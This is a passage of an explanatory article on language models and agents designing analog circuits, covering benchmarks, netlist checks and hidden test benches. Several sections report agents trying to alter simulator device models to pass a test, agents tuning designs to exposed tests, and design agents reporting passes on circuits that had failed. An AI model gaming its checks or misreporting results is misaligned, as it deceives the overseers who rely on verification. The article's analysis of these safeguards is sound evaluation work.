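(b − a)/1000 = 0 at node b.

The equation for node b gives b = a, and the equation for node a then gives a = 5. ngspice has solved the circuit correctly, but it is not the intended circuit. Hedayati Pirouzan writes that any SPICE program reproduces the result, except that some, such as PSpice, stop with an error when a node has only one connection.

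The circuits that only ngspice rejected had a different recurring fault, a node connected to nothing but two capacitors. The structural check accepts such a node because it counts connections. Direct current can't flow through a capacitor, so in DC analysis the node's equation becomes 0 = 0, which any voltage satisfies. ngspice then reports a singular matrix, meaning the equations have no unique solution.

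When a circuit failed the structural check, the software sent the model a description of the fault and prompted it for a correction. On a sample of 45 circuits, these repairs raised the number that passed the structural check from 18 to 38. The number that ngspice could run rose only from 35 to 41, and the number with the right components from 30 to 32. In one temperature-sensor circuit, the model added a resistor to connect a loose node. The circuit then passed the structural check, but the resistor shorted the source that represented the sensor, and ngspice could no longer run the circuit.

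The main result comes from one small, old model and a benchmark that Hedayati Pirouzan wrote alone. A stronger model, muse-spark-1.2-contributor, passed the structural check on all 150 circuits, so it produced no netlists with loose ends. ngspice ran 99.3 percent of its circuits, and one of the capacitor faults remained. The rate of 16 in 150 is therefore weak evidence about current models, but ngspice would still accept the faulty divider whichever model wrote it. None of the four checks tests whether a circuit works as intended, and even the stronger model used the wrong set of components in nearly 5 percent of cases.

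### What counts as a working circuit

Early systems for generating analog circuits did not have to produce circuits that met a full list of electrical limits. In AnalogCoder, from Lai and colleagues (2024), a language model writes Python code that builds a circuit, then uses simulation errors to correct the code. A task counts as solved when the code runs and the simulated circuit performs the requested function. Rajabi, Moussa and colleagues (2026) note in *ANALOGPORTBENCH* that AnalogCoder's 24 circuits use simple transistor models. AnalogGenie, from Gao and colleagues (2025), generates new topologies without taking a specification as input, so success could mean that a circuit was valid and original, but not that it reached a requested gain or bandwidth.

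Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SAFTAC*, set a stricter standard. A netlist has to pass a structural check, run in a test bench and, after an optimizer chooses the component sizes, meet every limit in its specification. They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on the results, with a reward of 1 for meeting every limit, −1 for failing the structural check and 0 for anything in between. Giving partial credit for each limit met lowered the success rate from 71.4 to 61.8 percent.

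The table shows how each model's first attempts ended, as percentages of 2,560 attempts on five kinds of circuit. SAFTAC is the model the researchers trained.

| Model | Success | Specification missed | No valid measurements | Structural failure | Invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTAC | 71.4 | 23.3 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8 | 40.3 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
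| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 22.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 38.6 | 31.1 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 25.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 31.7 | 31.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 32.3 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 almost never write an invalid netlist. Of the netlists from Opus 4.7, 93 percent have a sound structure and run, but two in five of those miss their specification. A miss doesn't always mean the topology is wrong, since the optimizer may have failed to find suitable component sizes. But Huang and colleagues derived the specification limits from reference circuits that they had sized and simulated, so at least one topology can meet them.

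With one chance to revise a failed design after seeing the simulation results, SAFTAC reached 78.2 percent, Opus 4.7 reached 70.4 percent, and GPT-5.4 reached 66.9 percent. Two of GPT-5.4's published failure rates may be in the wrong columns, because its syntax errors rise from 0 to 1.8 percent with feedback while its structural failures fall from 7.9 to 0.1 percent.

These circuits are small. SAFTAC's netlists contain 3.5 devices on average, and its 8,626 design tasks come from only 114 different netlists. SAFTAC succeeded in 3.1 percent of attempts, even with feedback, on a kind of two-input, one-output amplifier that it had not trained on. The standard for success also excludes PVT corners and mismatch, which caused many of the failures in the previous section.

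### Reading and editing netlists

A model can also interpret a circuit correctly and still make a mistake when editing its netlist. *NetlistBench* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests editing separately by giving models exact instructions, such as to add a particular transistor between named nodes. A program compares the edited netlist with the correct one, device by device and node by node, and counts any unrequested change as a failure. The benchmark has 2,342 cases.

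| Task | Six models without reasoning | DeepSeek-V4-Flash without reasoning | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a parameter | 96–100% | 98% | 99% |
| Add a device | 41–83% | 41% | 55% |
| Decide whether two netlists describe the same circuit | 49–90% | 49% | 97% |
| Make 3 dependent edits | 28–80% | 44% | 74% |
| Make 15 dependent edits | 0–34% | 0% | 31% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 80 percent of the three-step tasks and 26 percent of the fifteen-step tasks. If mistakes were independent, it would have completed 0.8^5, or 33 percent, of the fifteen-step tasks. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend splitting long edits into steps and checking the structure after each one. They ran each case only once, and most of the models they tested are small or old, so stronger models may do better.

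A program can check whether two netlists describe the same circuit without using a language model. It represents each netlist as a graph of devices and nodes, then searches for a way to relabel one graph so that it matches the other. Ma and colleagues used such a program to check their own answer key. A match proves that the two netlists have the same equations, but circuits that don't match can still behave the same way. For example, a 2 kΩ resistor behaves the same as two 1 kΩ resistors in series.

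### Specifications that no circuit can meet

Sometimes the correct answer is that no design exists. Rajabi and colleagues tested whether models recognize this when they port a working circuit to a different manufacturing process. Six models received circuits for a 0.18-micrometer process and had to produce versions for SKY130, an open PDK, usually with a 1.2 V supply instead of 1.8 V.

Four of the 54 tasks were impossible by a small margin. One required two matched current sources, one connected to the supply and the other to ground, to keep their currents equal over a 1.06 V output range. Each source needs some voltage across it to work, so the output can move over at most 1.05 V of the 1.2 V supply. The models could declare a task infeasible. The table combines their answers at two levels of reasoning effort.

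| Model | Impossible tasks flagged, of 24 answers | False alarms, of 300 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18 | 40 |
| GPT-6-sol | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-6-luna | 8 | 31 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3 | 0 |

Only Opus 5.5 was reliable. Haiku 5.5 caught most of the impossible tasks, but fewer than a third of its warnings were right. GPT-6.1-sol was the best of the OpenAI models at porting, but it usually returned a design that missed the impossible limit without a warning. These rates are rough because they come from only four impossible tasks, all on simple circuits.

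Lower supply voltages also made some possible tasks much harder. One amplifier stacks five transistors between the supply and ground, and a 1.2 V supply is too low for them all to work properly. Sonnet 5.5 only resized the transistors, and three of them left their intended operating region. Opus 5.5 replaced the stack with a two-stage amplifier and met every limit. Opus 5.5 solved 52 percent of the possible tasks when it had up to three attempts with simulation feedback, and 32 percent when it made three independent attempts.

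Rajabi and colleagues simulated the models' designs only under typical conditions at 27 °C, although they had verified their own reference designs at five process corners. Because a netlist can satisfy the listed limits in ways that no engineer would accept, they also added rules such as one that no component may connect the input directly to the output.

### Who writes the test

A simulation can reject an impossible or faulty design only if the test bench measures the right quantity under the right conditions. Huang and colleagues had circuit experts write a test bench template for each kind of circuit, and scripts filled in the loads and limits. They also translated some established test benches for ngspice and compared the results with those from a commercial simulator. Rajabi and colleagues showed the models the specification and test conditions but not the test bench files. Analog Design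 Bench, covered in the next section, also hides its electrical test.

Even test benches written by experts can hide faults. The SAFTAC test bench for oscillators gives the circuit a small push to start it, so it can pass an oscillator that would sometimes fail to start on its own, like those in the Rambus problem. For amplifiers with two outputs, the test bench supplies an ideal feedback loop to keep the outputs centered, but a manufactured amplifier would need a real circuit to do that.

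A test bench can also reject good circuits. Hedayati Pirouzan's first version required ngspice to find a DC operating point for every circuit. Six of the nine circuits that failed in one early run were relaxation oscillators, which have no steady state. They passed once the test simulated them over time from suitable starting voltages.

### From a datasheet to a test bench

In *AnalogVerifier*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu, Wang and colleagues automate the writing of test benches, which they say can take engineers several months. Their program starts from the datasheet for a chip, which describes the chip's pins, electrical limits and operating conditions in text, tables and formulas. The program splits the datasheet into short blocks because a language model can lose details in a long text.

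The model turns each requirement into a record with five parts: the quantity to measure, a relation such as "at least", the limit, the operating conditions and the requirement's location in the datasheet. It then groups these records into test tasks. For example, it may combine an amplifier's offset voltage and input current in one DC analysis.

Next, the program decides when to switch on each input. The language model labels each pin as power, bias, control or signal, and a fixed rule requires them to settle in that order. The start time of pin p is

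σ(p) = max(σ(q) + δ_qp),

where q stands for every pin that must settle before p, and δ_qp is the waiting time between them. If the bias has to wait 10 µs after the power, the control pin 5 µs after the bias, and the signal 2 µs after the control pin, the signal starts at 17 µs. Liu and colleagues call the schedule correct by construction, but that holds only if the model has labeled the pins correctly. A test that always uses the recommended order also can't show what happens when a signal arrives before the power has settled.

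Language models make arithmetic mistakes, so the program calculates the limits separately. The model writes a formula, and SymPy, a Python library for algebra, evaluates it over the permitted range of each parameter. For a voltage divider with an exact 5 V supply, the formula is 5·R2/(R1 + R2). If R1 is 1 kΩ and R2 is 3 kΩ, each accurate to 1 percent, the output should be between 3.731 and 3.769 V.

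Liu and colleagues define the limits as the true extremes but say the program finds them with interval arithmetic. Plain interval arithmetic gives a range of 3.68 to 3.83 V, which is too wide because R2 appears twice in the formula. The same problem made the computed range for the resistor and capacitor too wide. In a reachability proof, a range that is too wide can only stop a good circuit from passing, but when used as a test limit, it lets bad circuits pass.

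Finally, the language model fills a test bench template with the schedule and limits, and ngspice runs it. The program makes up to five rounds of corrections:

- After a syntax error, the language model rewrites the code.
- If the simulator can't find a solution, the program multiplies the waiting times by 1.5 and tries again.
- If a measured value misses its limit, the program checks whether every variable in the formula appears in the datasheet's parameters or pins. If so, it reports a real design fault. Otherwise it derives the limit again.

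A formula can be wrong even when every variable in it is known. If the model confuses the two resistors and writes 5·R1/(R1 + R2), the formula passes the check because it contains the same variables as the correct one, but it gives 1.25 V instead of 3.75 V. The program would then report a correct divider as faulty and accept one with its resistors swapped.

### High pass rates with missing tests

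Liu and colleagues tested AnalogVerifier on five industrial datasheets of 8 to 32 pages, using three language models. When the models wrote test benches directly from the datasheets, at most 9.1 percent worked. With AnalogVerifier, between 82.3 and 100 percent worked. Much of the improvement came from the corrections. Without them, the rate for the comparator fell as low as 28.8 percent.

A test bench passes if its syntax is valid, it runs in the simulator and it produces a meaningful measurement. The pass rate doesn't show whether the test benches together cover the datasheet. The table compares the pass rate with recall, the share of the tests chosen by human annotators that the program also found.

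| Circuit | GPT-5.1 recall | GPT-5.1 pass rate | Claude Sonnet 4.5 recall | Claude Sonnet 4.5 pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | 62.5% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Power converter | 69.4% | 100.0% | 88.9% | 98.3% |
| Comparator | 47.6% | 95.5% | 85.7% | 95.1% |
| Ring oscillator | 16.1% | 92.6% | 93.5% | 95.9% |
| Single-to-differential converter | 43.8% | 82.3% | 87.5% | 92.3% |

For the ring oscillator, GPT-5.1 wrote 27 test benches and 25 of them passed, a pass rate of 92.6 percent. But its recall corresponds to 5 of 31 reference tests, so 26 things that the annotators wanted to test had no test bench. The pass rate does not measure these omissions.

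Claude Haiku 4.5 found all 31 reference tests, along with many others. Across all the circuits and models, only 22.7 to 63.6 percent of the testable tasks matched a reference. Some of the rest may be useful tests that the annotators left out, but an engineer would have to read them to find out. The pass rate also doesn't measure whether a test bench would reject a faulty circuit. A team can check this by planting faults, such as disconnecting R2 from the divider. If the test bench still passes, it doesn't test the output voltage properly.

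### When the circuit and its test share a mistake

One of SAFTAC's training examples shows how a separate test bench can reveal a misreading of the task. The task was to design an amplifier that drives an external load of 18 pF, which the test bench would supply. The netlist also included a capacitor from the output to ground, so the amplifier had to drive both capacitors, and its bandwidth was 51.1 MHz instead of the required 54.1 MHz. The suggested correction was to remove the extra capacitor.

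If the same model had also written the test bench and treated the load as part of the netlist, it would have left the 18 pF out of the test bench. The amplifier would then have driven one capacitor instead of two, its measured bandwidth would have been higher, and the design might well have passed. Passing would have shown only that the circuit and the test bench were based on the same reading.

As a rough estimate, suppose a model misreads 5 percent of the requirements in a specification, and someone else who writes the tests independently misreads 5 percent. Both will misread a given requirement 0.25 percent of the time. For a specification with 11 requirements, like those of the amplifiers that Long and Zhu optimized, the chance that both misread at least one of the same requirements is about 2.7 percent. If the circuit and tests come from a single reading, the chance of at least one shared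 mistake is 43 percent.

Using a second language model may help less than this calculation suggests, because an ambiguous sentence can mislead both models in the same way. Running more simulations with the same test bench doesn't help. Automatic repair can do harm, because it changes the circuit or the test until the circuit passes.

AnalogVerifier gives each limit a reference to its place in the datasheet, so an engineer can check a few dozen formulas against their sources instead of reading all the simulation code. The engineer also needs a separate list of required tests, because the references don't cover requirements that the model overlooked. If the tests will be used to accept or reject a circuit generator's output, someone should finish both the formula check and the list before the generator starts, and the generator should have no way to change the tests.

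### Rules that hold for any netlist

Some checks don't use the specification, so misreading it can't affect them. A netlist is a finite list of connections, so a program can search all of it, even though the circuit's voltages can take infinitely many values. The consequences in the table follow from circuit laws and hold for all component sizes and PVT corners.

| Rule | What a violation implies |
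|---|---|
| Every node connects at least two terminals | The lone terminal carries no current, so a resistor or capacitor there does nothing |
| Every node has a path to ground through components that can carry direct current | The DC equations don't determine the node's voltage |
| No closed loop contains only voltage sources | The sources contradict each other, or the current around the loop could have any value |
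| A transistor's drain and source connect to different nodes | Its channel can't carry current from one part of the circuit to another |
| Every named subcircuit and device model has a definition | The simulator can't write the circuit's equations |

Every node needs a direct-current path to ground because the circuit equations don't otherwise fix its voltage. If a group of nodes connects to the rest of the circuit only through capacitors, raising every voltage in the group by 1 V changes no currents, because the voltage differences inside the group stay the same and no direct current flows through the capacitors. So if one set of voltages solves the equations, infinitely many others do. The group may also connect to transistor gates, which draw no direct current in the usual models. Raising the gate voltage then changes currents elsewhere, but the equations still don't fix that voltage.

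A program can check this rule by starting at ground and marking every node it can reach through resistors, inductors, voltage sources and transistor channels. Any unmarked node violates the rule. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the netlist, so the check would be practical even for a million components. It would also reject nodes between two capacitors, which Hedayati Pirouzan's structural check accepted.

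The rule about definitions catches a common mistake. When gpt-4o-mini wrote SPICE netlists without the fixed format, ngspice ran only 71 of 150. In 23 of the 79 failures, the netlist used a subcircuit, usually an amplifier, that it never defined. The test software may have caused some of the other failures, but counting every doubtful case as a success would raise the total only to 94.

SAFTAC's structural check found a current mirror in which one transistor had both its drain and source on the output node, violating the drain-and-source rule. The model fixed it by adding a new node between that transistor and the one below. Designers sometimes connect drain and source on purpose to use a transistor as a capacitor, so an automatic check should reject such a connection unless a person has approved it as an exception.

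A netlist that satisfies every rule can still be wrong. For example, the voltage divider could have a 1 nF load capacitor added between node a and ground, and the lower end of R2 connected to the 5 V supply instead of to ground. Every node then connects at least two terminals and has a DC path to ground, and ngspice runs the netlist without an error or warning. The output is again 5.00 V, and only a test that checks for the correct value of 2.50 V can reject the circuit.

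## Design agents against a hidden electrical test

A language model that can run a simulator could have measured 5.00 V at the divider's output and corrected the mistake itself. Such a system, called an *agent*, writes files, runs programs, reads the results and tries again, often for hours. This makes it much more likely to find its own errors, but also gives it more time to find weaknesses in the test used to grade its work.

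Written questions about circuits are now too easy to show what the best models can do. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tested 73 models on 50 questions by the circuit designer Behzad Razavi. The top score rose from 28.83 to 98.33 percent in 30 months. Weaker models often recognize a circuit by its shape and answer for the textbook version, even when the drawing shows a different type of transistor. For further progress, the team recommends benchmarks in which agents design circuits, such as Analog Design Bench, which Zhang and Jang helped build.

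### Public requirements and hidden tests

Analog Design Bench appeared in September 2026. Its 50 tasks come from 17 chip designers and include amplifiers, voltage references, data converters, oscillators and radio circuits. For each task, the agent has two hours to write a transistor-level netlist for SKY130, the open process that Rajabi and colleagues also used. It receives the full specification, the circuit's external connections, a list of permitted components and some test benches to use during development.

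A separate program, the verifier, then simulates the submitted netlist in its own environment. It tests the same published requirements, but with test benches hidden from the agent. It gives no feedback during the attempt, so the agent has to decide when the circuit is finished.

Hiding the test code matters even though the requirements are public. Suppose an amplifier's output must settle within 40 ns, but the test bench measures it only once, at exactly 40 ns. An output that crosses the right voltage at that moment and then overshoots would pass. An agent that knows only the requirement has to make the output settle, but one that could read the test bench might tune the circuit to cross at 40 ns instead, either deliberately or because its search rewards passing.

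Before any electrical test, a *legality check* examines the netlist. SPICE offers ideal components that no factory can make. One line can describe an amplifier with a gain of a million, unlimited bandwidth and no power consumption, which would meet most amplifier specifications without any transistors. The check therefore allows only certain component types for each task. Fifteen tasks allow no ideal resistors, capacitors or inductors, while the other 35 allow some. The check also restricts which files the netlist may load and which instructions it may give the simulator.

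A legal netlist goes on to the electrical tests. The verifier groups them into *scoring gates*, such as one for noise and one for settling time, and a circuit passes only if

l ≤ m(c) ≤ u for every measured quantity m and every listed condition c,

where l and u are the lower and upper limits (some quantities have only one). If a simulation fails to find a solution, runs out of time or omits a required measurement, the gate fails. Without this rule, a circuit that crashed the simulator could escape a test that it would have failed.

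### How one converter gets 2,083 checks

The team counts one check for each requirement at each condition. The 50 specifications each contain between 11 and 2,083 checks. The one with the most is for a 5-bit digital-to-analog converter, which turns each of 32 input codes into a voltage.

Suppose the ideal output rises by 50 mV from each code to the next. The specification limits two kinds of error to a quarter of a step, or 12.5 mV here. *Integral nonlinearity* (INL) is how far an output lies from the ideal straight line, with one value for each of the 32 codes. *Differential nonlinearity* (DNL) is how much a step differs from 50 mV, with one value for each of the 31 steps. The output must also rise at every step, a property called monotonicity.

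The verifier checks these requirements under 19 conditions: 11 PVT points and eight mismatch cases. The remaining requirements apply only at the PVT points.

| Requirement | Checks per condition | Conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| INL | 32 | 19 | 608 |
| DNL | 31 | 19 | 589 |
| Monotonicity | 31 | 19 | 589 |
| Errors at the two ends of the range | 2 | 11 | 22 |
| Power | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Three checks on each of six code changes | 18 | 11 | 198 |
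| Output resistance at six codes | 6 | 11 | 66 |
| All | | | 2,083 |

The six code changes each switch many bits at once, such as from 01111 to 10000, because these changes tend to disturb the output most.

The total overstates how much the test covers, because a converter that passes the DNL checks can't fail the 589 monotonicity checks. The DNL checks require every step to be within 12.5 mV of 50 mV, so each step is at least 37.5 mV and the output always rises. The eight mismatch cases use fixed random seeds, which makes the verdict repeatable but gives little indication of how many manufactured converters would work.

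The number of checks is also a poor measure of how hard a task is. The table shows how many of the 15 agent configurations passed each task at least once in three attempts.

| Task | Checks | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5-bit digital-to-analog converter | 2,083 | 8 |
| 8-to-1 analog multiplexer | 2,040 | 13 |
| Amplifier with full-range input and output | 797 | 2 |
| Amplifier for a multi-stage converter | 70 | 2 |
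| Class-D power amplifier | 30 | 15 |
| 2 MHz oscillator | 11 | 8 |

### What the agents achieved

A configuration combines a model, a reasoning-effort setting and a *harness*, the program through which the model edits files and runs commands. Each of the 15 configurations attempted every task three times, for a total of 2,250 attempts. The share of attempts that met the full specification ranged from 8.0 to 78.0 percent across configurations and averaged about 38 percent.

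The legality check rejected 1.1 percent of attempts. Of the attempts that did not pass overall, 98.3 percent had no recorded legality rejection but failed the electrical tests. Finding most of these agents' failures therefore takes a simulation rather than a structural check, and often a particular measurement at a particular condition.

Programming skill predicts these results only loosely. Configurations that scored between 67 and 70 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, passed between 31 and 78 percent of the analog attempts. The agents ran about 100 tool commands per attempt on average, but the number of commands was an even weaker predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.08 with pass rate across configurations. Failing attempts usually continued until time ran out.

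Extending the time limit from two to six hours raised pass rates by 14 to 20 percentage points in the five configurations that the team compared. This may slightly overstate the benefit, because the two-hour scores for seven of the 15 configurations came from the last netlist saved in the first two hours of a six-hour run. An agent with four hours left may be in the middle of a change at that point, whereas an agent with a two-hour limit has a reason to finish by then.

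The team also tried giving agents written design guides. The seven guides changed the final pass rate by between −6.0 and +3.3 percentage points. The longest, a library of about 14,500 words on the circuits in the benchmark, added one pass across 150 attempts. Results improved on 11 tasks and got worse on 12.

Supplying the right topology worked much better. For each task, the team took a working reference circuit and replaced its sizes with placeholders, so the agent still had to choose every value. This raised the pass rate of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by 30 percentage points at two hours and from 59.3 to 78.0 percent at six hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 10 points at two hours but only 0.7 points, or one attempt, at six hours. It could evidently find suitable topologies on its own given enough time.

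Even with the correct topology, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 22 percent of the time, so choosing sizes was still a substantial problem. The supplied topologies also matched the tasks exactly. An engineer who searches a company's library of old designs will usually find something similar that needs changes, which would help less.

These pass rates also don't describe analog design tasks in general, because the team tried proposed tasks on six configurations and dropped those that were easily solved. Five of the six then took part in the main comparison, which makes the ranking less fair, since the remaining tasks may be harder for those five than for the other ten. The results will also age quickly. The OpenAI models tested were GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, all older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in the month the benchmark appeared.

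### Four runs at one amplifier

In one task, agents must design an amplifier that reproduces a sampled voltage with a gain of 1. The output must settle within 40 ns, with a static error of at most 0.01 percent and noise of at most 300 µV. The specification has 370 checks in 15 scoring gates. During four six-hour runs, the team saved the netlists as the agents changed them, then tested them all afterward. Codex and Kimi Code are harnesses, and Sol, Terra and Luna are OpenAI models.

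| Agent | First passing netlist | Final netlist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 98 minutes | Passes, submitted at 99 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Kimi Code | 182 minutes | Fails on noise, submitted at 265 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | 230 minutes | Passes, submitted at 245 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | None | Has no operating point |

The agent in Kimi Code had a correct amplifier after three hours, kept editing for another 83 minutes and submitted a worse one. Its noise was 317.7 µV, about 6 percent over the 300 µV limit. If this noise is inversely proportional to the square root of capacitance, as in a sampling capacitor, removing the excess would take 12 percent more capacitance, because (317.7/300)² is 1.12. But a larger capacitor takes longer to charge, which makes the 40 ns limit harder to meet. Improving one quantity can easily worsen another, so an agent needs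 to repeat all its tests after every change.

Something similar happened with a 4-bit analog-to-digital converter. GPT-5.6 Sol had a passing circuit after 16 minutes, but the version it submitted after 59 minutes failed. The submitted version met its limits on distortion and power. It also produced all 16 output codes correctly, so it would have passed a test with only one input voltage per code. But when the verifier raised the input slowly in fine steps, the output code sometimes went down.

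Such losses were rare. Of the 990 runs whose saved versions the team could score completely, 15 had a passing circuit and then submitted a failing one. If the agents had seen the verifier's verdicts, they could have stopped those 15 runs at a passing circuit. But they could also have used the verdicts to adjust their circuits to the hidden test, or submitted flawed designs until one happened to pass. Avoiding that seems worth losing 1.5 percent of runs. An agent can reduce the loss by saving every version that passes its own tests and returning to the best one.

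Luna's run failed differently. The last netlist the simulator could run met only the power limit and had a static error of 11 percent, 1,100 times the limit for that error. The agent then widened each of two output transistors from 1 to 4 µm, with 10,000 copies of each in parallel. Each then had a total width of 40 mm, which might suit a power switch but not a small amplifier. The change pushed the transistor model outside its valid range. The simulator found no operating point, so every electrical check failed.

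### Changing the device models instead of the circuit

While preparing the tasks, the designers and reviewers read the records of trial runs to look for shortcuts. They found that agents had tried, among other things, to change the temperature coefficients in the PDK, which determine how strongly each simulated device reacts to heat.

A voltage reference shows why such a change would be useful. One task requires an output of about 1.2 V that drifts by no more than 50 parts per million per degree Celsius, which allows a total change of about 10 mV between −40 and 125 °C. Designers usually achieve this by adding a voltage that falls with temperature to one that rises, in the right proportion. If all the temperature coefficients were zero, a much cruder circuit could pass. The simulator would still solve the equations correctly, but no factory could make the devices they describe.

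The team revised the task files and legality rules in response to such shortcuts. Only the netlist enters the verifier's isolated environment, where the simulator uses a protected copy of the PDK. If an agent edits its own copy of the PDK, the verifier's result now stays the same, and the agent's simulations no longer predict it. The legality check blocks altered models and simulator instructions inside the netlist.

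A proof checker needs much less protection, because a formal proof contains its own justification and anyone can recheck it on another computer. Its operators still have to protect the checker, the statement to be proved and the permitted axioms. An extra axiom could make a false statement provable, much as an altered device model could make a bad circuit pass.

A netlist contains no justification. All the evidence comes from the simulation, so the team have to protect everything that affects it.

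| Part of the test | What could happen if an agent changed it |
|---|---|
| Device models | Real weaknesses, such as drift with temperature, disappear |
| Simulator settings | The solver accepts inaccurate solutions or uses the wrong temperature |
| Test benches and measurement code | The test measures the wrong node, or measures at a convenient moment |
| Random seeds | The mismatch cases become ones that suit the circuit |
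| Handling of missing results | An unfinished simulation counts as a pass |

The simulator is also a much larger program than a proof checker, and the netlists it reads can contain commands as well as components. This makes it harder to be sure that a netlist can't influence its own test, so people have to trust the legality check too.

A test can also be wrong without any tampering. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) had agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 design an 11-bit analog-to-digital converter for SKY130, including its layout. The main requirement was a signal at least 60 dB stronger than its combined noise and distortion. In one run, the finished layout passed in simulation with 66.99 dB. But the extraction tool had treated the capacitance between signal wires as capacitance to ground, which hid the interference between them. When the capacitance was modeled between the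 wires, the result was 57.67 dB, below the requirement.

In Yoshioka's experiment, a separate supervising agent caught this because it recalculated the results from the raw waveforms and reran the layout checks instead of relying on the design agents' reports. Yoshioka found this separation essential, since the design agents sometimes reported a pass when the circuit had failed.

### Errors that a protected PDK still contains

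Locking the PDK stops an agent from changing the device models, but the agent can still benefit from errors in them. Each model is reliable only within the range of measurements the manufacturer fitted it to. Outside that range, it may still produce a result, but the result may be inaccurate. The failure of Luna's circuit was obvious because the simulator found no solution. A plausible but wrong result is more dangerous because it can let a faulty circuit pass.

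For the standard 1.8 V n-type transistor, SkyWater PDK's *Device Details* give a valid range of 0 to 1.95 V for both the drain-source and gate-source voltages. Some circuits are designed to produce higher voltages, such as the charge pump in one Analog Design Bench task, which uses capacitors to raise a voltage to between 2.2 and 2.8 V. A 1.8 V transistor connected from that output to ground would be outside its valid range, and a real one might also wear out early. SKY130 has other transistors whose models are valid at higher voltages. A program can catch the wrong choice by checking that every transistor's terminal voltages stay within its valid range throughout the simulation.

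Models can be inaccurate inside the range too. For an n-type transistor 7 µm wide and 0.15 µm long, the same documentation gives a typical model threshold of 0.645 V. The factory's electrical test specification is nominally 0.700 V, with an accepted range of 0.661 to 0.739 V, so the typical simulated transistor would fail the factory's test. This could be a misprint, since the documentation also lists an impossible threshold of −8.505 V for another transistor. The maximum currents in the model and the specification agree to within 0.1 percent, but a designer who depends on the threshold would still have to find out which number is right.

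The models also introduce error by dividing transistors by size. No single set of coefficients fits every width and length, so manufacturers split the sizes into *bins* and fit each one separately. VLSIDA's *SPICE Device Models* explains that the coefficients jump at the boundaries between bins. Users on GitHub reported that the released SKY130 models show behavior that no physical transistor has, and suggested that binning may be the cause.

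An agent can exploit such a jump without intending to. Suppose a transistor's simulated gain rises by 3 percent when its width goes from 0.99 to 1.01 µm, only because the simulator has switched to another bin. A search for higher gain will tend to stop just past the boundary, and the circuit may then need that extra 3 percent to pass, which the manufactured transistor won't have. Simulating the finished circuit again with each transistor's size moved slightly to either side of any nearby boundary can reveal this. If a tiny change in width turns a pass into a fail, an engineer should check the model before trusting the circuit.

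### What a pass doesn't cover

The team say that a pass means a circuit meets the listed electrical limits, but does not certify it for manufacture. Most of the evidence still missing for certification concerns conditions and physical properties that the tests don't cover.

The 2 MHz oscillator has 11 checks, which cover frequency and output swing at five combinations of process, voltage and temperature, and power at one. None of them tests whether the oscillator starts from different initial voltages, and the Rambus oscillators failed to start from some. Tests of a voltage reference could also miss a peak in its output between two tested temperatures. Because the test conditions are public, an agent can tune its design to those points even though the test code is hidden.

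Circuit size doesn't count either, unless a task limits it. A netlist could meet its noise limit with capacitors so large that no company would pay for the silicon. The results also apply only to SKY130. A circuit designed for that process would need new sizes, and perhaps a new topology, in a more advanced one.

Layout is probably the largest omission. In Yoshioka's experiment, three schematics met the 60 dB requirement before layout, at 61.2 to 66.8 dB. All three failed the first accurate simulation after layout, losing 8 to 13 dB. Every 6 dB corresponds to about one bit, so an 11-bit converter lost between one and two bits of useful resolution. After further work, two designs met the requirement again, while the third ended at 59.90 dB and had timing problems.

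*AnalogLayoutWorld* (Li, Chen, Mai and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately by asking agents to lay out 40 fixed SKY130 netlists, some taken from Analog Design Bench. All the netlists had passed simulation before layout. Across 13 configurations, 91.1 percent of attempts produced a layout file, but only 21.3 percent met every requirement. The best general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, produced layouts with the correct components and connections in 98.3 percent of attempts. The circuit also passed every simulation with parasitics in 82.5 percent of attempts, and 70.8 percent met all the requirements, including those on shape and area. Novara, the company's own layout system, met all the requirements in 72.5 percent.

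Some of the remaining faults don't show up in simulation. One netlist described a voltage regulator that delivers 30 mA. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drew a layout that passed the geometry check, the comparison with the netlist and every simulation. But all the output current had to flow through ten *vias*, small vertical connections between metal layers. Too much current gradually moves the metal atoms, and the connection can eventually break. The manufacturer's limit is 0.48 mA per via at 90 °C, so the ten vias could safely carry 4.8 mA, and the layout needed at least 63. GPT-6 Astra's layout for the same regulator had 462 vias in the same place.

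More electrical simulations would not have found this kind of damage, because the circuit equations don't include it. A separate program has to compare the current in each connection with the manufacturer's limit. *AnalogLayoutWorld* includes such a comparison in its quality score, but a layout can still meet all the benchmark's requirements with too few vias. The paper also cautions that its checks don't replace a manufacturer's final approval or guarantee how a chip will perform.

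Analog Design Bench plans to release its verifier, including the hidden tests, so that other researchers can reproduce the results. Future agents may then train on the tests or read them during an attempt, so later versions will use new ones. A company that uses such a test to accept or reject circuits would have to keep it private and replace it if a design agent gained access.

Neither benchmark includes measurements of manufactured chips, and Yoshioka's results also come from simulation. If the device models share an error, every hidden test bench that uses them will repeat it.

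## Machine-made circuits judged by measurement

Measuring a manufactured circuit does not depend on device models, because the real transistors, wires and noise produce the result. A design agent also has no simulator to tamper with. But a measurement covers only the devices tested, under the laboratory conditions at the time. In the 1990s, a program designed circuits entirely by trial and error on real hardware, and some of them depended on those conditions in ways nobody had expected.

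### A tone detector bred on a chip

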